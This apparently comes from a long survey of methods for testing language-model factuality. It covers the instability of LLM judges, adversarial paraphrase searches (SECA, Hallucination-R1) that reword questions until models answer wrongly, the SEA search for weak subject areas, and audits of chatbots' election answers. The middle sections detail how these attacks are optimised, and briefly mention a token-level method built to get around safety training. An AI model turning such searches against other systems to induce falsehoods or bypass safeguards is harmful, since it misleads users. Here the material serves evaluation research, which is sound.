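An LLM judge avoids the errors of rigid matching, but it is also a language model responding to a prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five judge models in October 2026. They had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each established judging prompt, then compared the scores each judge gave the same material at a temperature close to zero.

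They measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When they repeated the same prompt five times, κ was 0.89. With paraphrased prompts it averaged 0.40 in their main table, although the text gives 0.24. Human annotators given the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80. Temperature affected agreement about as much as wording did, since κ fell to 0.39 when the judges ran with identical prompts at temperature 0.7.

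κ averaged 0.47 for judging whether an answer is correct, the task closest to factuality testing, and ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. These judges gave scores from 1 to 5, so a change from 4 to 5 counted as a disagreement. SimpleQA's three grades leave less room for such changes, so the low figures should not be applied to them directly.

Rephrasing the judge's prompt also changed which model ranked first. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models on correctness with questions from SQuAD v2, and the models changed places in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. The rankings used only 100 answers per task, so models of similar accuracy could easily swap places.

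Judges also differ in how often they change their verdicts when they judge the same item again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts on repeat judgments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. As with bad paraphrases, small error rates add up over a set. If a judge misgraded 5% of answers independently, 23% of five-wording sets would contain at least one wrong grade, compared with 1% at an error rate of 0.2%.

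Judges do much better on short factual answers with a clear reference than these general results suggest. In Hua and colleagues' check, the judge agreed almost perfectly with people on SimpleQA (κ of 0.98), but less well on NarrativeQA (0.67), where answers about stories can take many forms. The choice of judge can still affect measured stability. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when it judged its own answers, and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

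Subasic and colleagues recommend combining verdicts from several judging prompts and accepting a score only if more than half agree. On one dataset, this gave a correlation with human scores of 0.63, compared with 0.54 for averaging the verdicts. But more than 40% of the items scored on a scale did not reach a majority, and leaving them out probably removes the hardest cases. When the team used the average for those items instead, the method beat plain averaging on only one of three datasets.

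In a paraphrase test, the judge's prompt should also stay the same for every wording. If the researcher inserts each paraphrased question into it, the judge's prompt changes along with the model's, and either change could alter the grade. Giving the judge the original question every time avoids this. The researcher can also regrade a sample of unchanged answers, using both the same judging prompt and a reworded one, to measure how many grades change because of the judge alone.

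## Searching for wordings that make a model fail

A few paraphrases can easily miss the wording that a model is most likely to answer incorrectly, so some researchers search for it. For a fact *f*, let *P(f)* be the set of equivalent prompts and *w(p)* the chance that the model answers prompt *p* incorrectly. The goal is to find the prompt in *P(f)* with the highest *w(p)*.

If 1% of the possible wordings of every question make a model fail, five random paraphrases will include a failing one for only about 5% of questions, while 270 will include one for about 93%. A small random sample can therefore make the model's worst-case performance look much better than it is. A search that builds on its most promising attempts may find a failure in fewer tries.

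### Is the worst wording predictable?

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether researchers could recognise a bad wording in advance, which would make a search unnecessary. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a small general-purpose benchmark, and the team checked and corrected them by hand. The team tested ChatGPT and six open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. GPT-4 Turbo scored each response by comparing it with one of its own, so the scores measure general quality rather than factual accuracy.

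Llama-2-70B-chat scored 32.2% with the original requests. It averaged 54.9% on the best of the 11 wordings of each request and 9.4% on the worst. The worst-case score fell as the team included more wordings, from 29.2% with one to 14.0% with five and 9.4% with all 11.

The worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another. The two Gemma models shared a worst wording on 13% of requests, compared with about 9% expected by chance. The values of Kendall's *W* that Cao and colleagues report are equivalent to average rank correlations of about 0.16 between the Llama models and 0.10 between the Gemma models, which is very little agreement. They describe the agreement within model families as moderate, but *W* is well above zero even for random rankings when there are only two or three models.

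A prompt's perplexity had no consistent relationship with the score, and a small classifier trained on Llama-2-7B-chat's internal activity did little better than chance at picking the better of two wordings. The team also showed models the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would lead to a better response. The most accurate model, Llama-2-70B-chat, was right 59% of the time. Some of the variation between wordings may be noise that would also appear if the same prompt were repeated, which no predictor could anticipate.

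Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, introduced PromptSET, a benchmark for predicting whether a model will answer a factual question correctly. They took 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and from HotpotQA, which often requires combining several facts, and had two small models write nine variations of each question. They recorded which prompts Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo answered correctly, then tested methods of predicting the result from the prompt alone.

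None of the methods worked well. When asked whether it could answer each prompt, Llama 3.1 predicted success for more than 90% of them. These predictions were right for 49% of the TriviaQA prompts and 17% of the HotpotQA prompts. A trained text classifier reached 66% accuracy on TriviaQA. The most accurate method on HotpotQA, designed to predict whether a search query would return good results, reached 71%. However, the published precision and recall imply that Llama answered only about 11% of the HotpotQA prompts correctly, so always predicting failure would have been about 89% accurate.

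A classifier can also do better than chance on PromptSET by recognising easy questions, even if it cannot tell which wording of a question will fail. Some of the variations are not equivalent to the original question. One changes "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" to ask for a "geographical location", which allows answers other than Khartoum.

More recent work has found features of queries that correlate with wrong answers, but not a way to choose between paraphrases. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, measured 17 linguistic features of 369,837 real queries. Hallucination was more common for queries with deeply nested clauses or missing details, and less common for queries with a clear purpose. These correlations come from comparing different queries, so the difficulty of the subject could explain some of them. Adding a missing detail also changes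 the question, so the result would not be a paraphrase.

### SECA: propose, score and check

Since nobody can reliably predict the worst wording, the alternative is to try wordings on the model itself. Liang and colleagues did this with SECA in October 2025. They treat the search as constrained optimisation, which means maximising one quantity while satisfying fixed conditions:

maximise log *P*(*y*\* | *x*), subject to *E*(*x*, *x*₀) = 1 and *x* ∈ *X*.

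Here *x*₀ is the original multiple-choice question, *x* is a rewording, and *y*\* is the letter of the wrong option to which the model assigns the highest probability. *E* is 1 if an LLM judge rates the two questions as equivalent, and *X* is the set of rewordings that another language model can produce, a restriction that keeps the text readable.

The search starts with three copies of the original question and repeats four steps:

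1. **Propose.** GPT-4.1-nano writes three rewordings of each of the three current candidates.
2. **Score.** A program measures how probable the wrong letter is under each rewording, and drops any that do not beat the best one so far.
3. **Check.** GPT-4.1-mini compares the remaining rewordings with the original question and rejects any it does not consider equivalent.
4. **Select.** The three highest-scoring candidates go into the next round.

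With up to 30 rounds, SECA can try 270 rewordings per question. Using a probability as the score lets the search make gradual progress. If a rewording raises the chance of the wrong letter from 1% to 20%, the model will usually still answer correctly, but the search can build on that rewording. A right-or-wrong grade would usually stay the same. The method needs only these probabilities, not the model's weights, so it also works on some commercial models. SECA checks each rewording against the original question, rather than the previous candidate, so that small changes in meaning don't build up.

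The team tested seven models on MMLU questions. It kept only the 347 questions, in 16 subjects, for which every model gave the correct letter the highest probability. The models then answered at temperature 1, giving a letter and an explanation. An attempt counted as a failure if the letter was wrong and GPT-4.1 found an error in the explanation.

As a baseline, Liang and colleagues asked each model the original question the same number of times to control for sampling noise. The table shows the share of questions with at least one failure, averaged across the team's results for the 16 subjects.

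| Model | Original, 1 try | SECA, 1 try | Original, 30 tries | SECA, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 28.8% | 55.8% | 82.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | under 1% | 6.3% | 10.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | under 1% | 16.9% | 6.5% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | under 1% | 13.2% | 1.9% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | under 1% | 18.1% | 1.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | about 1% | 24.5% | 5.0% | 34.6% |

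The baseline matters most for the two Llama 3 models. With 30 tries, Llama 3.1 8B failed on more than half of the questions in their original wording, so the 82.6% for SECA greatly overstates the effect of rewording. GPT-4o-mini almost never failed on the original questions, so sampling noise explains very little of its 27.6%.

The GPT models also tended to fail repeatedly once SECA found a bad wording. GPT-4o-mini's failure rate on a single try was about two-thirds of its rate over 30 tries. In a separate test on about 100 of the questions, GPT-4's rates were even closer, at 28.5% and 33.6%. When GPT-4 failed on a reworded question, it usually gave a wrong answer each time the question was repeated, so resampling would not have revealed the problem.

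SECA's other comparison, with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, is less informative. That method was designed to get around safety training, and it changes individual tokens, which usually produces gibberish. It caused failures on less than 10% of questions, fewer than the unchanged originals did, and the judge rejected at least 96% of its prompts as not equivalent to the originals. A comparison with 270 random paraphrases that passed the same check would be better, because it would show how much the search contributes.

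Many MMLU questions require reasoning, so the results also reflect more than factual recall. Liang and colleagues found that SECA had less effect in several subjects that depend mainly on recall. For GPT-4o-mini, the failure rate over 30 tries was 7% in international law and 11% in philosophy, compared with 46% in mathematics.

SECA can miss failures because it aims for one particular wrong answer and tries only the wordings its proposer generates. *REALISTA* (2026) describes the restricted range of wordings as a general limit of methods that edit text directly. Methods that search a model's internal representations can explore more possibilities, but they often produce text that is no longer a valid rephrasing.

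*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, August 2026) adapts SECA to questions about a supplied text. It measures faithfulness to the text rather than factuality. One of its datasets uses deliberately false passages, so a model that ignores the passage and gives the true answer counts as failing.

### Hallucination-R1: training a model to find failures

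SECA starts a new search for every question. Yu and colleagues instead trained a small model, Hallucination-R1, to write paraphrases that are likely to cause errors. Once trained, it can paraphrase a new question without a search. They published it in September 2026 in two versions, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

The paraphrase generator trains on about 7,000 short factual questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset, all of which Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly. It writes several versions of each question. A reinforcement-learning method called GRPO then compares the versions' rewards and makes the generator more likely to produce those with higher rewards.

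The reward has three parts:

- **Equivalence.** An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, decides whether the paraphrase has the same meaning. If not, the total reward is zero. If so, the paraphrase earns one point.
- **Diversity.** A program ranks the equivalent paraphrases of a question by how much they differ from one another in wording and in their numerical representations. The most distinctive earns one point, the least distinctive earns none, and the others fall in between.
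- **Error.** Qwen2.5-3B answers the paraphrased question. A clearly wrong answer earns the generator two points. An answer that is only broader or narrower than the reference, such as "artist" instead of "painter", earns one.

Training has two stages. The first rewards only equivalence and diversity. Without it, so many paraphrases would fail the equivalence check that the generator would rarely receive a useful signal about errors. The second stage adds the error reward and gives zero to any paraphrase that Qwen2.5-3B answers correctly, so a successful paraphrase earns between two and four points. The point for imprecise answers may encourage vaguer questions.

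Yu and colleagues report two error rates for questions that a model first answered correctly. The first is the worst-case error rate over five paraphrases. The second is the single-paraphrase error rate, which is the share of these questions for which one paraphrase passes the equivalence check and leads to a wrong answer.

The table gives both rates for the larger generator, with the single-paraphrase rate first. PopQA is another set of short factual questions.

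| Model answering | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% / 86.7% | 37.6% / 82.2% | 48.0% / 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8% / 71.1% | 36.5% / 80.9% | 55.1% / 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6% / 71.2% | 38.1% / 81.9% | 48.4% / 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% / 51.4% | 46.3% / 60.8% | 41.7% / 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% / 26.0% | 8.3% / 17.6% | 6.2% / 14.6% |

GPT-5 was much more robust than the others. Its worst-case rates ranged from about 12% to 26% across the datasets and both generators. They were slightly lower with the smaller generator, at 25.3%, 13.3% and 11.9%.

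The two rates together show whether failures are concentrated in a few questions. On SimpleQuestions, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-3B failed on single paraphrases about equally often. Trying four more paraphrases raised the share of questions with at least one failure by 12 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 47 points for Qwen2.5-3B, so DeepSeek-V3 must have failed repeatedly on many of the same questions. Some of its failures on PopQA may be grading errors, because a program required an exact match and could reject a correct answer written differently.

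Training probably contributed less to these error rates than Yu and colleagues suggest. They gave the untrained generators the same instruction to use confusing wording. When Qwen2.5-7B answered TruthfulQA questions, paraphrases from the trained 3-billion-parameter model produced rates of 45.5% and 85.8%. Paraphrases from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model with no special training, produced 50.8% and 84.5%.

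Much of the generator's improvement during training came from producing valid paraphrases more often. Before training, its single-paraphrase error rate in this test was 30.3%, but only 65% of its paraphrases passed the equivalence check. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an error rate of about 47% per valid paraphrase. The same calculation gives about 52% for both the trained generator and DeepSeek-V3. Training therefore made a small model about as useful as a large one, but made its valid paraphrases only slightly more difficult.

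Paraphrases that caused errors were hard to recognise from their form. Yu and colleagues found that they were slightly longer and more complex on average than the others, but the two groups overlapped almost completely. SECA's successful prompts also tended to be longer than the originals and to use more varied vocabulary.

### Was it the wording or the run?

Unlike SECA, Hallucination-R1 has no baseline that repeats the original question. Yu and colleagues argue that they don't need one because they turned off sampling in the answering models, so any new error must come from the paraphrase. This is reasonable for the open models they ran themselves, although small numerical differences between runs could also change an answer.

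It is less convincing for GPT-5. The model accepts only the default temperature of 1, according to an API error message quoted by a user in *GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, so its answers probably varied from run to run. If it had a 4% chance of answering wrongly each time, whatever the wording, it would fail at least once in five tries on 18% of questions, which is within the 12–26% that the team measured. Variation between runs would probably be concentrated in a few uncertain questions, which would reduce its effect, but only repeated runs of the original questions could show how much it contributed.

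### Training on difficult paraphrases

Prompts that make a model fail can also serve as training data. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Hallucination-R1's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions training questions, paired with the correct answers. They tested it on up to eight paraphrases of each test question, written by four generators. The table shows the results with Hallucination-R1's paraphrases.

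| Measure | SimpleQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 21.2% → 26.4% | 14.3% → 17.0% |
| Strict accuracy | 6.1% → 16.9% | 3.8% → 8.1% |
| Best-case accuracy | 38.3% → 35.4% | 24.3% → 23.0% |

Strict accuracy rose much more than average accuracy, while best-case accuracy fell. The same pattern appeared with all four generators, so the model had not simply adapted to Hallucination-R1's style. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made answers more consistent without adding much knowledge.

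The experiment does not show that difficult paraphrases are better training data than ordinary ones, because it did not include a model fine-tuned on ordinary paraphrases or on the original questions. Fine-tuning on either could also have taught Qwen3-8B what kind of answer these datasets expect.

### What a worst-case error rate means

GPT-5's worst-case error rate of 26% is the share of questions it first answered correctly but then got wrong in at least one of five attempts with deliberately difficult wordings. It does not measure how often GPT-5 answers factual questions wrongly overall, or how often users would get a wrong answer.

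The worst-case rates are hard to compare across models because each covers only the questions that model first answered correctly. On the SimpleQuestions test, that was 55% of questions for GPT-5 and 21% for Qwen2.5-3B. Shares of all questions are easier to compare. Combining the two sets of figures shows that GPT-5 stayed correct under the original wording and every accepted paraphrase for about 41% of all questions, and Qwen2.5-3B for about 3%.

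Testing only questions that a model first answered correctly also makes weak models look less stable than they are, since some of their correct answers are lucky. Qwen2.5-3B first answered 31% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly. If every answer were luck, with a 31% chance of being right under any wording, the model would fail on 69% of single paraphrases and on at least one paraphrase in 99.7% of sets of five. The measured rates were 48% and 87%, so its answers were not pure luck, but some of these failures may be on questions that it first answered correctly by luck.

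Worst-case rates grow with the number of attempts, and that number differs between methods. Hallucination-R1 uses five paraphrases, while SECA uses 270 followed by 30 sampled answers, so a higher rate for one method does not show that it is better at finding failures.

The judge's mistakes also matter more in a search for failures, because the search will tend to keep any rewording that changes the correct answer but still passes the judge. The two people who checked SECA's judge rejected 23% and 32% of the pairs it had accepted. These shares are close to GPT-4o-mini's 27.6% failure rate, so in the extreme case bad rewordings could account for nearly all of its failures. This is unlikely, because many inexact rewordings leave the correct option unchanged, but finding out would require people to check the prompts that caused failures.

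Hallucination-R1 carries a similar risk because its training rewards any paraphrase that DeepSeek-V3 accepts. Two other LLM judges accepted 84% and 86% of its TruthfulQA paraphrases, close to DeepSeek-V3's 87%, so the generator had probably not learned to exploit flaws specific to DeepSeek-V3. But these figures cover all its paraphrases, and the share of bad ones may be higher among those that caused errors.

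Even a perfect search would not show how often users encounter failures. In the example where 1% of wordings fail, trying 270 of them would find a failure for 93% of questions, but someone who asked each question once in a random wording would get a wrong answer only 1% of the time. The 93% matters to a developer guarding against someone looking for a wording that fails. Estimating the risk for ordinary users requires a representative sample of the wordings they use.

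## Searching for subject areas where a model fails

Rewording a question tests how consistently a model gets one fact right, but it does not reveal the subjects on which a generally accurate model does badly. A fixed benchmark often misses these too. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every subject in a benchmark except railway history, where it is 40% accurate. If railway history supplies 2% of the questions, the model's overall accuracy is 89%, only one point lower than it would be without the weakness.

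Breaking the score down by subject helps only if each subject has enough questions. A benchmark of 1,000 questions spread evenly over 50 subjects has 20 for each. If a model had the same 20% chance of error on every question, the worst subject would typically show an error rate of about 40% by chance alone. Testing the model on new questions in that subject would reveal that it is no weaker there, but many benchmarks have no unused questions.

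The alternative is to test a few subjects, see where the model fails, and ask more questions nearby. This resembles SECA's search over wordings, but each step tests a new fact with its own correct answer, so the researcher needs a reliable source of answers instead of a check that two wordings are equivalent. A model that fails on a new fact may never have learned it, so the failure doesn't show the instability of a model that answers one wording correctly and an equivalent one wrongly.

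### Stochastic error ascent

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced stochastic error ascent (SEA), a method for finding the parts of a large reference work on which a model makes the most mistakes, within a fixed budget. It needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models. SEA is unrelated to the similarly named SECA.

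The team used English Wikipedia, with 7.1 million documents divided into 28.8 million "paragraphs", each of which is a section of a page. The search works as follows:

1. **Start at random.** A program draws 40 paragraphs, spread over 13 broad Wikipedia categories.
2. **Write questions.** GPT-4o reads each paragraph, writes multiple-choice questions with four options, and rephrases them. Each paragraph gets 25 questions.
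3. **Test the model.** The model answers without seeing the paragraph. If it gets more than half of the questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error", and the program removes it from the knowledge base so that the search cannot return to it.
4. **Retrieve similar paragraphs.** The program ranks other text by its semantic similarity to the source errors. It compares page summaries first and then the sections of the most similar pages, which is much faster than comparing every section. It draws the next 40 paragraphs at random from the best matches.
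5. **Link and prune.** The program records which source errors led to which later ones, and drops those that led to little.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. Semantic similarity suits this task because the search needs related facts rather than the same fact, though it is a poor test of whether two questions are equivalent.

The records in the last step form a directed graph, with an arrow from each source error to the similar ones found in the next round. For a paragraph *p*, let *D(p)* be all the paragraphs that can be reached by following arrows from it, and let *T(v)* be the model's error rate on paragraph *v*. The cumulative error of *p* is the average

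π(*p*) = (1/|*D(p)*|) Σ *T(v)*, summed over every *v* in *D(p)*.

If this average is below 0.5, the program stops using *p* as a guide. For example, a paragraph about a tram line might have an error rate of 60% but lead only to paragraphs with error rates of 40% and 20%. Their average is 30%, so the program would drop it. (The published definition links only paragraphs with error rates above 0.5, whose average could never fall below 0.5. The actual program probably also counts retrieved paragraphs on which the model did better.)

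In 20 rounds, SEA tests 800 paragraphs with 20,000 questions. That is about one in 36,000 of Wikipedia's paragraphs, so the search can't show that the model has no weaknesses on the rest. Testing GPT-4o this way cost about $41, mostly for writing the questions.

### Comparisons with other methods

Song and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. All were well behind the best models of late 2026.

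The closest competitor was AutoBencher, which takes a topic and repeatedly retrieves related pages to build a difficult benchmark. With the same number of questions, the average error rate across the eight models was 0.38 for SEA and 0.30 for AutoBencher. For DeepSeek-V3, the rates were 0.42 and 0.26. The paper's headline figure of 26.7% more errors is the relative increase between the two averages, and the absolute difference is 8 percentage points.

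The team also compared SEA with Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model proposes new tasks from its own knowledge without a reference work. SEA found 40.7 times as many errors for the same budget. But this multiple is hard to interpret because it compares the number of paragraphs a model failed with the number of tasks it failed.

The best evidence for the search itself comes from an experiment with four of the models, in which the team replaced the similar paragraphs with random ones. The error rate then barely rose from round to round, while with the full method it rose steeply before levelling off. Without pruning, the search fell behind the full method after a few rounds. A model's errors therefore cluster by subject, at least enough for earlier failures to help find later ones.

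### Keeping wording failures out

A model might fail a question because of its wording rather than its subject, so a single badly worded question could lead SEA to search a subject that the model knows well. To guard against this, Song and colleagues rephrase each question several times and use the average error over all 25 questions on a paragraph. If a model knew every fact in a paragraph but had an independent 10% chance of failing on each wording, it would almost never get 13 of the 25 questions wrong.

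SEA averages results over paraphrases, unlike a worst-case test, where a single failure counts. Averaging makes SEA less sensitive to bad paraphrases. GPT-4o is told to keep the meaning the same but also to add enough information to make the question clear, so some versions may be easier than others. The 25 questions cover fewer than 25 separate facts because some are rephrasings of others.

### Multiple-choice questions written by a model

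Error rates on multiple-choice questions understate how much a model doesn't know, because some guesses are correct. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest has an error rate of 0.75(1 − *k*). SEA's average error rate of 0.38 would then mean that the models knew only about half of the answers. To exceed the 50% threshold for a source error, a model would have to know fewer than a third of the answers to a paragraph's questions.

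To check whether the errors were confined to this format, Song and colleagues took five questions GPT-4o had missed and rewrote them as open-ended requests. GPT-4o got these wrong too, for example dating James B. Stump's doctorate to 1998 instead of 2000. Five questions are too few to show how often errors carry over to open-ended requests.

Five students checked 1,000 of the generated questions against the source paragraphs and found every answer present and correct. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o copied the answers accurately, but it does not show that the questions were fair to a model that could not see the paragraphs. One question asks which event included a series by the photographer Mimi Cherono Ng'ok, and the reference answer is African Photography Encounters. If another event had also included the series, the question would have two correct answers, and checking only the source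 paragraph would not reveal the second.

Another of the team's experiments is also reason for caution. They took 1,000 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and gave it the text retrieved for each one. Its accuracy rose to only 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Song and colleagues conclude that the model mostly relied on its memory instead of the text. That may be part of the explanation, but a model this capable can usually find an answer in a short passage. Some of the retrieved passages may not have contained the answer, or some of the questions may have been unclear. Someone would need to read a sample of the failures to find out.

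GPT-4o was also one of the models tested. Since it wrote the wrong options as well as the questions, it may have ruled out those options more easily than other models did.

### Which subjects turned up

When the search started from the 13 categories, the errors of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini were concentrated in culture and the arts. Qwen2.5-72B and the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output were both weak in health and fitness and in the natural sciences. The team then ran the search on six models from random starting points, without categories. The most common topics included baseball, American football, transport projects, Olympic and Paralympic swimming, music and Russian localities.

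Wikipedia has many pages on minor athletes, seasons and villages, full of names, dates and results that few other texts mention. Rare facts are hard for models on any subject, so these models' errors about sport don't show that they are bad at the subject. A fair comparison between sport and chemistry would use facts that are about equally well known.

Models partly shared their weak areas. The team tested seven of the models on the questions that SEA had found for the others, and measured how closely their answers correlated. The correlation between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini was 0.917 on the questions found for GPT-4o, but only 0.423 on those found for GPT-4o-mini. Models from different developers typically correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5. By contrast, Cao and colleagues found that models hardly agreed on which wordings were worst. The two studies measured agreement differently, but it makes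 sense that models would share weak subjects more than weak wordings, because they learn from similar text.

Predicting failures without testing the model was harder. Song and colleagues trained a small classifier on 4,402 paragraphs to recognise the ones where GPT-4o would get most questions wrong, but the classifier was right only about two-thirds of the time.

### Why SEA's error rate is not the model's error rate

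SEA selects paragraphs that a model is likely to fail on, so an error rate of 0.38 applies to questions about those paragraphs, not to all questions about Wikipedia. The overall error rate can't be worked out from the search results.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 questions. Models A and B both have an error rate of 60% in one weak subject and 5% everywhere else. The weak subject covers 1,000 questions for model A and 200 for model B. A search tests each model on 40 random questions, finds the weak subject, and draws the remaining 160 questions from that subject.

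| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions in the weak subject | 10% | 2% |
| True overall error rate | 10.5% | 6.1% |
| Expected errors in the 40 random questions | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Expected errors in the 160 targeted questions | 96 | 96 |
| Error rate found by the search | 50% | 49% |

The search gives almost the same result for both models, although model A makes far more errors overall. The search correctly finds a subject with a 60% error rate, but it does not measure how large that subject is.

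A researcher can estimate the overall error rate by testing a random sample from each subject and weighting the results. If subject *s* makes up a share *wₛ* of all questions and the model's error rate on it is *eₛ*, the overall rate is Σ*wₛeₛ*. For model A, this is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 10.5%. The right weights depend on the purpose. A developer who wants to know how often users get wrong answers should weight each subject by how often users ask about it, since Wikipedia's balance of subjects is a poor guide to what people ask.

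### Starting from what users ask

FactBench, a 2025 benchmark, collects prompts from real users that often elicit errors. Its subjects therefore tend to matter more in practice than SEA's, which can include any village with a Wikipedia page. But like SEA, it selects for errors, so it is a poor measure of how often users get wrong answers.

One part of the FACTS Leaderboard (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) is a closed-book test of 2,104 questions based on topics that many users had shown interest in. The team chose the least common of these topics, had five open-weight models answer the questions from memory, and kept only the questions that all five missed. Three people then checked each question and answer.

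Any of those five models would score close to zero on this test, however much it knew about other things. The team used open-weight models so that the selection would not depend on the commercial models it planned to test. This makes the comparison between commercial models fairer, but their scores are probably still lower than they would be on an unfiltered set, because models share some weaknesses.

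FACTS has four tests in all. The table shows the accuracy of five models from different points in the ranking.

| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document | About images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 54.7% | 25.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |
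| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% | 41.5% |

These models' scores are 60 points apart when they answer from memory but only 16 points apart when they can search. The two tests use different questions, but the results suggest that a model's weakness in closed-book tests is a poor guide to how it will do with search.

Low closed-book scores can also have different causes. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the closed-book questions and got about half of the rest right. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5 declined far fewer, 14.0% and 13.3%, but Claude 4.5 Opus got 35.5% of the rest right, compared with 64.3% for GPT-5. Most of the 25-point gap between those two models therefore comes from wrong answers rather than refusals.

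The main results give one score per task type, not per topic, so they cannot show whether a model is weaker on politics than on sport. They are also a year old and do not include late-2026 models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Auditors can also choose a subject because mistakes in it would do harm, whether or not they expect the model to fail. Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, has done this with questions of public interest. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the charity's 2026 benchmark, staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They graded answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

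The grades covered five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive questions. However, some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. An average score hides this kind of local weakness, since a chatbot could do well on UK politics overall and still mislead people in Scotland.

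In a handful of cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. As the report's title suggests, an answer could be wrong one day and right the next. A paraphrase test would not measure this instability over time. Random sampling, a change in the search results, or an update to the chatbot could cause it. The correct answer to a question about current policy can also change. Asking each question several times on the same day would help separate sampling from the other causes.

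In an August analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several chatbots repeated misinformation, both before and after the charity had published articles correcting the claims.

### Seven chatbots on how to vote

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the prompts were closer to what real users type than most generated paraphrases are. They collected about 152,000 answers on 63 close races, covering candidates, controversies and voting rules.

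Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in the October sample were outdated or inaccurate (*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). They judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all subjects, only 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

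Error rates varied widely around the average. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, as were about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%.

Comparisons between chatbots also depend on how researchers access each one. A developer interface can lack instructions and tools that the public chatbot has, so a test run through that interface may measure the model rather than the product voters use.

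Other audits of election answers reported very different error rates, partly because they counted different things. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reported that 29% of answers to general English prompts were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of these were only incomplete or unclear. Inaccurate and outdated answers made up about 12% of the total, close to the 13.9% in the nonprofit's test. ISD chose states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which probably made the questions harder than average.

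A study by the company Forum AI gave a much higher figure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This measure is hard to compare with one based on short answers about deadlines, because a long answer makes more claims and so has more chances to contain an error.

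At the other extreme, CyberScoop reported on a study in which two models' error rates fell to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Yet ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. A voter who relied on such a list could miss a candidate even if every name on it was correct.

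## The same fact in a short answer and a long one

People often ask a chatbot for several facts at once, for example by requesting a biography or a list of candidates. A model may then get a fact wrong even though it answers correctly when asked for that fact alone, as in the earlier example of Einstein's date of birth.

A model can state the same fact differently in a short answer and a long one because it chooses each token based on everything before it, including its own answer so far. Predicting a birth date straight after the question is therefore different from predicting it after three sentences about physics. The extra text can change which of two similarly likely years the model picks, just as a paraphrase of the question can. An early mistake can also lead to another, as when a model gives the wrong year for the start of a war and then changes the end year to fit. The model may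 also leave out one of the facts.

### How SLAQ works

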